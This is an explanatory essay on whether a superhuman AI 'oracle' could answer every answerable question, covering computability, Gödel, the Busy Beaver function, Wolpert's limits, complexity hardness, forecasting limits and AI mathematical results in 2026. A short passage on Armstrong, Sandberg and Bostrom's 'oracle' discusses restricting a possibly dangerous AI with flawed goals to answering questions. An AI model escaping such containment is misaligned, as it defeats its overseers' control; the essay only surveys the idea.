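# Superhuman AI as an oracle, and human meaning when people are no longer needed

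## The idea of a machine that answers any question

Since the 1930s, mathematicians have studied what computers cannot do by imagining a device that is roughly a machine that answers any question. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) later applied the idea to machines that engineers might build. In its popular form, the idea is that an AI at least as capable as people would answer every question that anyone or anything could answer. People often add that humans would then have nothing left to contribute and that human life would lose its meaning.

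### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI is AI that can do every intellectual task about as well as a capable person. AI companies usually call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not qualify because it could only play chess. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015), the neuroscientist Christof Koch used as his standard an ordinary person who can drive, talk about pretty much any topic, serve on a jury and plan for a retirement decades away. Koch also included skiing down a mountain, so his standard covers more than intellectual skill.

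Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in virtually every intellectual field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gives it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom excludes corporations and the scientific community because they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect and do worse than a single person at many things. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

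Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the looser phrase "many very general cognitive domains". Wilks (2019) quoted it and noted that Bostrom admits it is vague. According to the book, a machine could be ahead in speed, collective size or quality. Koch illustrated speed with a machine that arrives at general relativity within an hour, which took Einstein a decade. Wilks doubted that speed alone could be enough, since very fast calculators have existed for decades and no one considers them intelligent.

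Both of Bostrom's definitions measure the machine against people. A system as far ahead of Einstein as Einstein was of a schoolchild would easily meet both, but it could still be unable to answer a great many questions.

### Two meanings of "oracle"

In AI research, an oracle is a system that only answers questions rather than acting in the world. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied this restriction as a way to contain a dangerous AI. They saw no strong reason to treat human-level intelligence as an upper limit, and worried about what a far more capable system with flawed goals might do. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

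In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the oracle with the genie, which carries out a command and then waits for another, and the sovereign, which pursues long-range aims by itself. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, includes his point that each type could more or less imitate the others. For example, an oracle could supply the blueprint for a bridge instead of building it as a genie would. The summary also gives the pocket calculator as an example of an oracle that is already superhuman in one narrow field. In this usage, "oracle" describes how a machine delivers its work, regardless of how many questions it gets right.

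The mathematician Alan Turing introduced the older meaning of "oracle" in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938, printed in 1939). He considered one type of question, whether a simple rule that assigns a number to every whole number gives zero infinitely often. One example is whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. Turing pointed out that Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, both unproved in 1938, can also be put in this form.

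Turing then supposed that we had "a kind of oracle as it were" that settles every such question, and said only that it "cannot be a machine". An ordinary computer with access to the oracle follows its table of instructions until it reaches one special state. It then submits a formula to the oracle, and its next state depends on whether the answer is yes or no. No computer program can settle this whole class of questions, which includes the Riemann hypothesis. Turing went on to prove that some questions about computers with such an oracle cannot be answered by any of those computers.

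The machine in the popular claim is something a laboratory might build, like the AI researchers' oracle, and it is always right, like Turing's. An oracle in this strong sense is an AI that correctly answers every answerable question. How much it could tell us depends heavily on which questions count as answerable.

### From the "last invention" to "everything else"

Turing wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) placed this passage early in a timeline of such ideas. By 1954, a question-answering machine had appeared in fiction, in Fredric Brown's one-page story "Answer", which Koch retold. Engineers link the computers of 96 billion planets and ask the resulting machine whether there is a God. It replies, "Yes, now there is a God."

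Most later writers repeat an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. That includes a better machine than itself, since people designed the first one. Its successors could do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good also wrote that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

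If Good's argument works, it shows that people could stop inventing things without progress stopping. His premises do not settle how fast the machines would improve or where the improvement would level off, and they do not imply that the last machine in the series could answer every question.

Laboratories have since adopted something close to Good's conclusion as a business plan. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Google DeepMind, described the original pitch to investors in a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026): "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else." Investors were confused, he recalled, "but we really meant it". He explained that "everything else" meant all the big questions in science, which is an enormous ambition but still much narrower than answering every question. Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up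 to major scientific organisation*, had described the mission more soberly as unlocking "answers to the world's biggest questions".

### Answering, solving and outperforming

Three claims about a machine are easy to confuse: that it answers any question, that it solves any solvable problem, and that it does everything better than people. None implies either of the others.

If a perfect oracle were asked how to end hunger, its correct answer might contain little that is new. The newsletter essay *The hard problems for superintelligence* classes starvation and poverty as problems of distribution, which need no new technology and persist partly because some people would have to give up privileges. Hunger would continue until somebody carried out the oracle's plan, because an oracle only answers questions and cannot deliver food. When Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence could eliminate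 poverty, he was describing a machine that could act and had advanced nanotechnology at its disposal.

For a universal problem-solver that is neither an oracle nor better than people, there is an actual algorithm. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, described a single program that solves any precisely specified problem almost as fast as the best program that provably solves it. One part of the program works through all possible proofs, looking for a proof that some other program solves the problem within a stated time. Another part works out which of the programs found so far has the lowest time limit, and a third runs that program. If t is the proven time limit of the best program on a given input, Hutter's takes at most

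5·t + d·(time needed to calculate t) + c

steps, where d and c do not depend on the input. The trouble lies in the constants, which Hutter called "tremendous". The bound on c doubles with every binary digit in the length of the proof that the program has to find. For a proof of 1,000 digits, about as much information as 125 characters of ordinary text, it already exceeds 10^300 steps. A child with a pencil would beat this universal solver at long division. And it needs a formal specification to start from. For poorly specified problems, Hutter wrote, the theorem "does not help at all", and most of what people ask each other is poorly specified.

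Chess shows that a machine can outperform every person in a field without being able to answer all of its questions. The best programs have long been stronger than any human player, yet nobody knows whether White can force a win from the opening position. Complete tables of perfect play exist only for positions with up to about seven pieces. The full game was still unsolved in September 2026, when Dornbusch, in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »* (2026), reported Musk's prediction that it will be entirely solved. Similarly, a machine might outperform people in every field, including physics, law and medicine, and still leave many of the hardest questions unanswered.

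Bostrom's claim was more careful than the popular one. He wrote in the 2003 paper that it is "hard to think of" a problem that a superintelligence could not "either solve or at least help us solve". This wording allows that a superintelligence might only help with some problems, and failing to think of an exception is weak evidence that there is none. On ethics, Bostrom claimed only that a superintelligence would answer questions more accurately than people, to the extent that those questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach.

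### What "solvable" means

Chess is solvable in principle because it is finite, chance plays no part, and both players see the whole board. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in any such game either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. *How to program a never-losing chess engine* (Romano, 2026) gives a procedure for finding a perfect strategy wherever one exists. The procedure follows the possible lines of play and works backwards, giving each position the best result that the player to move can force. Romano adds that the procedure may take a long time to find the strategy. Chess has far too many positions for it to be practical.

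A problem can be solvable in principle but require more computation than anyone could carry out. Faster computers and better methods keep extending what can be solved in practice, but a proof that no procedure can solve a problem holds for every future machine.

Other questions can't be answered without enough data. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, learned from about 150,000 structures that laboratories had measured over some fifty years. It then predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that most people had thought enough data and the right algorithms were at least ten or twenty years away. AlphaFold had barely enough measurements to learn from. An intelligent system has less evidence to reason from when nobody has made the measurements or the traces have gone. For example, the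 question of what a particular Roman baker said on a particular morning has a correct answer, but there may be nothing left to infer it from.

At Stanford, Hassabis based his case for the reach of AI on computability. He argued that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute anything computable, that most of the known universe is computable, and that the AI systems now being built will have the same power. This argument concerns only what is possible in principle, and an old laptop with unlimited time and memory could compute the same things. A superintelligence would differ from the laptop in what it could do within a year, on a limited budget, with the evidence available. The claim that AI would answer every answerable question is therefore more interesting when it is about what AI could do within those limits, but that version has to account for the examples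 of chess and the Roman baker.

### The chain from answers to meaning

The idea gets its force from the worry that AI would answer every answerable question, that people would therefore have nothing to contribute, and that their lives would therefore lose meaning. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) began from a world in which AI has gone well and no practical purpose requires human effort, and asked, "what is the point of human existence?" The worry assumes an answer to what Bostrom posed as a question, and each "therefore" needs its own support.

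Mathematical proof is the most direct evidence on whether AI could answer every question. A single unanswerable question refutes the claim that a machine could answer any question, but shows little about how much it could still do. The best evidence for that is the record of what AI systems have answered, which by December 2026 includes problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. No number of successes can show that AI could answer every question, however. Neither proofs nor records can settle the conceptual questions of whether someone who receives a correct answer thereby understands it, and who chose the question.

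The step from answers to contribution is partly a question for economics. A contribution is a difference for the better that a person makes to something others need or value. Economists can use models to work out when human labour would still make one, but the results are only as good as the assumptions about what machines cost and how many there are. The step also depends less on the oracle than the chain suggests. Machines that were merely better and cheaper than people at most work could displace them while thousands of questions stayed open, and a perfect oracle that only answered questions might leave plenty of work for people to do. Refuting the claim about answers would therefore not refute the claim about contribution.

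Whether life would lose its meaning is a philosophical question. Hassabis, asked about the effects of AI on society, listed it last and called it "even harder" than the economics. Philosophers test accounts of meaning with arguments and with thought experiments about people whom nobody needs. There are also real cases to study. Machines have surpassed chess players, Go players and now mathematicians, and many of them carry on, though they live in a world that still needs people for other things. Psychologists can measure how people who have lost a role feel about their lives. But someone might wrongly feel useless, or feel content in a life that a philosopher would call empty, so we need an account of meaning to judge whether the measurements support or weaken the chain.

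## What mathematics and physics prove no machine can answer

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can answer every question of one simple kind. His proof applies to every AI system that runs on today's computers. Kurt Gödel had found a related limit on mathematical proof in 1931, and the physicist David Wolpert later found a limit that holds even for machines more powerful than any computer. Other limits concern how long an answer takes to compute and how precisely someone must first measure the world.

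### Turing and the halting problem

A program that counts upwards and stops at the first number divisible by seven soon finishes. A program that stops at the first even number above two that is not the sum of two primes will finish if Goldbach's conjecture is false and run forever if it is true. The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. This problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers the yes-or-no question correctly in every case.

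The usual modern proof starts by supposing that somebody has written a program H that always gets this right. We could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

1. D asks H whether P would finish if it received its own text as input.
2. If H answers that P would finish, D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H answers that P would run forever, D stops.

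When D is given its own text as input, it loops forever if H predicts that it will finish, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so nobody can write a version of H that is always right.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because it can be drawn as a table. Each row stands for a program, each column for a program's text used as input, and each cell records whether the row's program finishes on that input. D does the opposite of what the diagonal records, so its behaviour differs from every row in at least one place. This is a contradiction, because D is also a program and must have its own row.

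The same construction works against any particular AI system A if we build D with A in place of H. A then either gives the wrong answer about D or never replies. If it never replies, D waits forever, so A has failed to give the correct answer, which is that D runs forever. The question therefore has a definite answer, and a different system might well find it, but we can build another program in the same way that that system fails on. The argument also applies to programs that consult Turing's imaginary oracle, none of which can decide whether every program of that kind halts. Hassabis's point that AI could compute anything computable is consistent with this, because the halting problem is not computable.

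An undecidable problem is always a class of questions. If the question is whether one given program halts, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" has the right answer, even if we can't tell which. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes that in general we cannot even tell whether a machine halts when it starts with no input. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends the result to practically every question about what a program computes, such as whether two programs always give the same output. Fortnow adds that people still knew how most well-designed programs worked, or at least how they were supposed to.

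Real computers have finite memory, so a program that runs forever on one must eventually return to an earlier state, and a large enough second computer could in principle detect this. But one megabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000 possible states, so the repeat could take far too long to appear. A computer with finite memory is also less capable than the machine in Turing's proof, so it can't solve the general halting problem either.

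### Gödel's theorem and the Busy Beaver

Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a program to check whether a proof is valid. If such a system is free of contradictions and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, there are statements about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove.

A version of this follows from Turing's result. Suppose a system proved only true statements and, for every program, proved either that it finishes or that it runs forever. A computer could then check all possible proofs in order of length until it found the one about the program in question. This would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system with enough arithmetic and computer-checkable proofs cannot prove its own consistency.

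The Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is a concrete example. Consider all Turing machines with n internal states that read and write only zeros and ones and start on a blank tape. There are finitely many, and some never stop. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that does stop. Anyone who knew BB(n) could solve the halting problem for these machines, because a machine still running after BB(n) steps will never stop. So no program can calculate BB(n) for every n.

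For one to four states, the values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five, the value is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that runs this long in 1989, and in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, gave a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping. For six states, a contributor who goes by mxdys gave a lower bound in 2025. If N is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below, then BB(6) is larger than the value of a tower of N twos.

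Deciding whether a six-state machine ever stops can also require hard mathematics. One such machine, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It stops if the odd numbers along the way ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. When the Busy Beaver Challenge found the machine in 2024, mathematicians expected that it would never stop but had no method for proving it.

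The standard axioms of mathematics, a system of set theory known as ZFC, cannot settle the value of BB(n) once n is large enough. In 2023 Johannes Riebel described a 745-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and stops only if it finds one. Rohan Ridenour cut the number of states to 643 in 2025, and later constructions need fewer still. Suppose ZFC could prove that BB(643) is some number N. If Ridenour's machine were still running after N steps, it would never stop, and this whole argument could be written as a ZFC proof. ZFC would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent.

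BB(643) is therefore a definite whole number that no proof from the standard axioms can identify. Stronger axioms might settle it, but mathematicians would have to decide whether to trust them, and they too would fail to settle BB(n) for some larger n.

In mathematics, whether the popular claim holds depends on what "answerable" means. If it means that the accepted axioms settle the question, the claim is true in principle but hardly needs AI, since a simple program that checks all possible proofs in order would eventually find each answer. If it means that the question has a correct answer, as the question of BB(643)'s value does, no computer program can answer all such questions correctly.

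### Wolpert's question about the machine's own answer

Turing's proof covers computers. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) showed that an oracle based on undiscovered physics would also be unable to answer some questions, because the results require only that the machine is part of the universe it answers questions about.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a simpler version. An inference device is a pair of functions on U, the set of all possible histories of the universe. The setup function, X, gives the way the device has been prepared, including the question it is set up to answer. The conclusion function, Y, gives its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device infers a physical quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that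 value. For example, a device infers whether the sky will be cloudy at noon if one setup guarantees a correct answer to whether it will be cloudy and another guarantees a correct answer to whether it will be clear. The definition covers observation, memory and control as well as prediction, and it counts answers that are right by accident.

Wolpert's first theorem is that no device can infer everything. Suppose a machine hears a question at ten o'clock and answers at eleven. Let V be the set of all histories in which it answers "yes" at eleven, whatever the question, and let V′ be the set of states those histories reach at noon. The question is "Will the universe be outside V′ at noon?"

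If the machine answers "yes", the universe is in V at eleven and in V′ at noon, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no" or gives no answer, the universe is outside V′ at noon, so the correct answer was "yes".

The question resembles "Will you answer no to this question?", but it refers only to the physical state of the universe at noon. It has a correct answer, which a bystander could give as soon as the machine answered.

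The proof doesn't depend on how the machine works or what the laws of physics are. The machine's answer is itself a fact about its universe, and the question asks for the opposite of that fact. Wolpert notes that the result holds even in a finite universe with no chaos or quantum effects, and for machines that are more powerful than a Turing machine or can use faster-than-light signals. Programming the correct answer into the machine beforehand makes no difference. According to the 2007 paper, the results would even apply to oracles, "if there can be oracles in our universe".

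The theorem still applies if a builder adds a second machine designed to answer the question the first cannot answer, then a third, and finally an overseer that picks the right machine for each question, because the whole collection is itself a single device.

Wolpert's second theorem is that two devices that people can set up independently cannot both infer each other's answers. For example, somebody asks Bob whether Alice is answering "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob is answering "no". If Bob correctly answers "yes", Alice is answering "yes". But if Alice is also correct, Bob is answering "no", which is a contradiction. Bob answering "no" leads to a similar contradiction. In any group of such devices, at most one can infer all the others.

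These theorems show that no machine can answer every answerable question, but the questions they use to prove it are ones nobody urgently wants answered. The nearest everyday case is a person who decides to order tea if the machine predicts coffee, and coffee if it predicts tea. The machine cannot announce a correct prediction to this person, although a prediction kept in a sealed envelope could be right. Most forecasts that affect their own outcomes are easier to handle. Wolpert points to engineering methods that already account for how people or systems respond to a prediction.

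### Proved hardness

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used a diagonal argument with a built-in time limit to prove that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. It follows that some problems take exponential time, meaning the number of steps multiplies by some factor each time the input grows by a fixed amount.

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n-by-n board is one of these problems. They left out the rule that makes a game a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Any algorithm that finds the winner from every position needs time that, in the worst cases, grows exponentially with the size of the board. If the time doubled with each added row, a computer a million times faster could handle boards only about 20 rows larger, even if a superintelligence had designed it.

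The theorem does not apply to ordinary chess, because the board has a fixed size. Nobody has proved that ordinary chess has no shortcut to perfect play.

### Assumed hardness and the refutations of October 2026

For most problems that computer scientists call hard, no one has proved that a fast algorithm is impossible. Because decades of searching have not turned one up, researchers hypothesize that none exists.

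Two of the best-known hypotheses concerned the problems 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). In 3SUM, the task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. In APSP, the task is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network with n points, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps. The hypotheses were that no algorithm could reduce either exponent. Researchers had also found many other problems that seemed just as hard, because a faster algorithm for any of them would give a faster one for 3SUM or APSP.

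Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the key algorithm and checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean.

Earlier work had shown that both problems can be solved by calculating selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Ordinary fast multiplication calculates every entry. The new algorithm modifies a method Don Coppersmith published in 1982 to skip steps that contribute only to unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication methods, without success.

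The links that had served as evidence that one hard problem was as hard as another could now be used to transfer the speed-up between them. "The hypotheses were made to be tested," Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote, and they count the result as a success for their field.

Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) soon went further. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* gives a complete faster algorithm for 3SUM in about five pages. The same approach refuted the corresponding hypothesis for every odd number of terms from five up, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed as an open question. The barrier had stood for decades even though there was a fairly short way past it.

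The Exponential Time Hypothesis was also refuted in October, when Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs that it is false. It concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be made true by some choice of their values. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes the hypothesis as the claim that solving the problem takes exponential time in the worst case. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who had used ChatGPT extensively but credited the main ideas to themselves.

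*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hundreds if not thousands of published results relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). It shows that a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which remains plausible, can support results of the same general kind. The weaker hypothesis rules out only algorithms that reduce the exponent from n to a smaller power of n, such as n^0.99, and nobody has proved it either.

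None of these refutations makes much practical difference yet. Ignoring constant factors, the improved 3SUM exponent saves about one percent of the steps on a list of a million numbers, and would halve the steps only on a list of about 10^376 numbers. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), one class of the new satisfiability algorithms brings no gain on problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

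So the failure of many capable people to find an algorithm turned out to be weak evidence that none exists. It was better evidence about how fast these problems can be solved in practice, at least for now, because they still take roughly as long as everyone thought. An AI might find a way past an unproved barrier, even one that people call a permanent limit. It can't find a way past the theorems of Turing, Gödel and Wolpert, or the result about n-by-n chess, because these are proved.

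### Where P versus NP stands

The best-known unproved barrier is the P versus NP problem, the question of whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can always find one quickly too. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku as an example, since a solution takes seconds to check but much longer to find. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying all groups of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this search, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for all.

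The P versus NP problem was still open on December 3, 2026. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Like most computer scientists, he believes that P and NP are different. Proving this would mean showing that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network, and he thinks nobody has a good approach to that. He compares pointing language models at the problem to getting cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

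Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, had come to nearly the opposite view a week earlier. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof that P and NP differ was not far off. AI systems had just begun to prove that certain calculations have no fast method, including one case that he had never expected to be much easier to settle than P versus NP. The recent results had a much smaller effect on his confidence that P and NP differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), he put it at 97% before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, 95% afterwards, and 96% once AI had proved an algebraic version of the conjecture.

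A reader called Patrick objected to Fortnow that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months. Patrick's example was the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres. Proving it once seemed to require ruling out every possible arrangement, but mathematicians eventually did it with techniques that did not exist in Kepler's time. The objection is a good one, because Fortnow's forecast depends on nobody having an approach, and the hypotheses refuted in October had depended on much the same thing.

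Proving whether P equals NP would not settle which problems an oracle could solve in practice. If P equals NP, the algorithm might still be too slow to use. If they differ, some cases of NP-complete problems will always be slow to solve, but programs already solve many of the cases that come up in practice.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast

Some questions about the future are hard because small errors grow. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, two states that are almost the same soon become very different, even when the laws are known exactly. If an error doubles every T days, an initial error e has grown to e × 2^(t/T) after t days. The forecast is useful until this reaches the largest error that its users can tolerate, which gives

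horizon = doubling time × log2(tolerated error / initial error)

If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by about 20 days, since 1,000 is roughly 2^10. Measurements a million times more accurate extend it by about 40 days. A forecast one year ahead would require an initial error about 10^55 times smaller than the tolerated one. More intelligence could improve the instruments and the calculations, but each extra day still requires reducing the initial error by the same factor.

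On this formula alone, there is no final limit, because better measurements always buy some extra time. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is one. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double much faster than errors in large weather systems, and they spread upwards to larger scales. In a common model of turbulence, a swirl half as wide changes in about 63% of the time. If the largest swirls take a time T to lose their predictability, each further halving of the smallest swirl that anyone measures adds less than the one before, and the total is

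T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7 T

Lorenz estimated that, however precise their measurements, forecasters could predict cumulus clouds no more than about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems no more than a few days ahead and the largest patterns no more than a few weeks ahead.

Lorenz's limit is an estimate from a simplified model and depends on how much energy small swirls contain. If energy falls quickly enough as swirls get smaller, small swirls change no faster than large ones, and the series has no finite sum, so the argument sets no limit. In the atmosphere, observations show that energy falls quickly at large scales but more slowly below a few hundred kilometres, which supports Lorenz's argument at the scales where it matters most. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues cut the initial errors in two leading weather models to a tenth and gained up to five days of forecast, compared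 with the 6.6 days the formula predicts if errors double every two days.

AI weather models offer a new way to test the roughly two-week limit on skilful forecasts. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, to produce forecasts for dates throughout 2020, adjusting the starting conditions until the output matched the later weather as closely as possible. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. They concluded that skilful forecasts far beyond two weeks are possible if the starting conditions are accurate enough.

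There are reasons to doubt that conclusion. They found the adjustments by looking at the outcome, which a real forecaster cannot do. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, errors fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked at four days. This means many of the adjustments had compensated for GraphCast's flaws. Tobias Selz and George Craig also found in 2023 that tiny errors do not grow rapidly in Pangu-Weather, as they do in conventional models. A model without that rapid growth will seem predictable further ahead than the real atmosphere is.

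Even with a limit on forecasting individual days, a machine could predict a lot about the future. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year, but climate records give a good estimate of the chance.

### The same limits apply to people

People cannot solve the halting problem in general, calculate BB(643) from the standard axioms, or play perfect chess on an enormous board. Some of Wolpert's examples of inference devices are people who consider a question and then answer it, so his first theorem applies to people as well as machines. A human bystander can answer the question that a given machine cannot, but a second machine can too, so these limits leave no role that only people can fill.

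The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows a difference between minds and machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. The argument starts from the assumption that some machine can prove exactly the mathematical truths that a person can. The machine's proofs form a formal system. If the system is consistent, the machine cannot prove the system's Gödel sentence, which amounts to the claim "this system cannot prove this sentence." A person who understands Gödel's argument sees that the sentence is true. The person has then established something that the machine cannot, so the person is not equivalent to that machine, or to any other.

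The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam had already made in 1960, is that the person has shown only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove that as well. To prove that the sentence is true, the person would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody would be in a position to know that about a system complicated enough to reproduce everything a human mathematician can prove. Mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it.

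Penrose tried to avoid this by assuming that human mathematical reasoning is sound and that we know it is. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a machine. We therefore have to reject the assumption.

C. H. Whiteley made a simpler objection in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that the sentence is true and say so, but Lucas contradicts himself if he does, and nobody concludes from this that he has a weaker kind of mind.

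Gödel himself argued more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve. He hoped for the first possibility but did not claim to have proved it.

A machine can also add its Gödel sentence as a new axiom, which produces a stronger system with a new Gödel sentence. In the 1938 work that introduced the oracle, Turing studied what happens when this step is repeated. A person who wanted to stay ahead would have to recognise that each new system is consistent, and this would become harder for the person too as the systems grew more complicated.

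## What AI systems had answered by December 2026

Between September and December 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. That year they also found attacks on cryptographic schemes that experts had studied for years. They did less well on freelance projects, forecasting, and work that depends on experiments.

The mathematical results came suddenly. In February, experts set ten research problems for AI to solve in a week. According to Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the immediate takeaway was that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August the company announced ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The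 blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quoted OpenAI's Noam Brown saying the company had tried other major problems without success: "Sadly no Millennium Prize problems (yet)." In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of those seven problems.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

OpenAI's agents solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, about five weeks later. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. The question was whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to prevent this by smoothing the motion.

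The agents proved that blowup can happen. In their solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches long and thin. The vortex speeds up as it shrinks, but its total energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations become enormous but cancel almost exactly, so the outside force can stay smooth while the speed grows without limit. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the equations stop describing real fluids in this situation.

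OpenAI described the work in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Staff gave separate groups of agents opposite versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that blowup is possible and others that it is impossible. Staff also assigned some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed useful ideas between groups.

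About 10,000 agents worked at the same time in the successful group, and the proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text), or roughly 13 million per agent. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

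OpenAI had started after hearing rumours about work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, and who deserves credit is still disputed. On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blowup can happen with no outside force. Terence Tao described the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

### The October release

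On October 6 OpenAI released 722 preprints on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Most of the results took far less effort than Navier–Stokes. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that a single agent usually produced each result from one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

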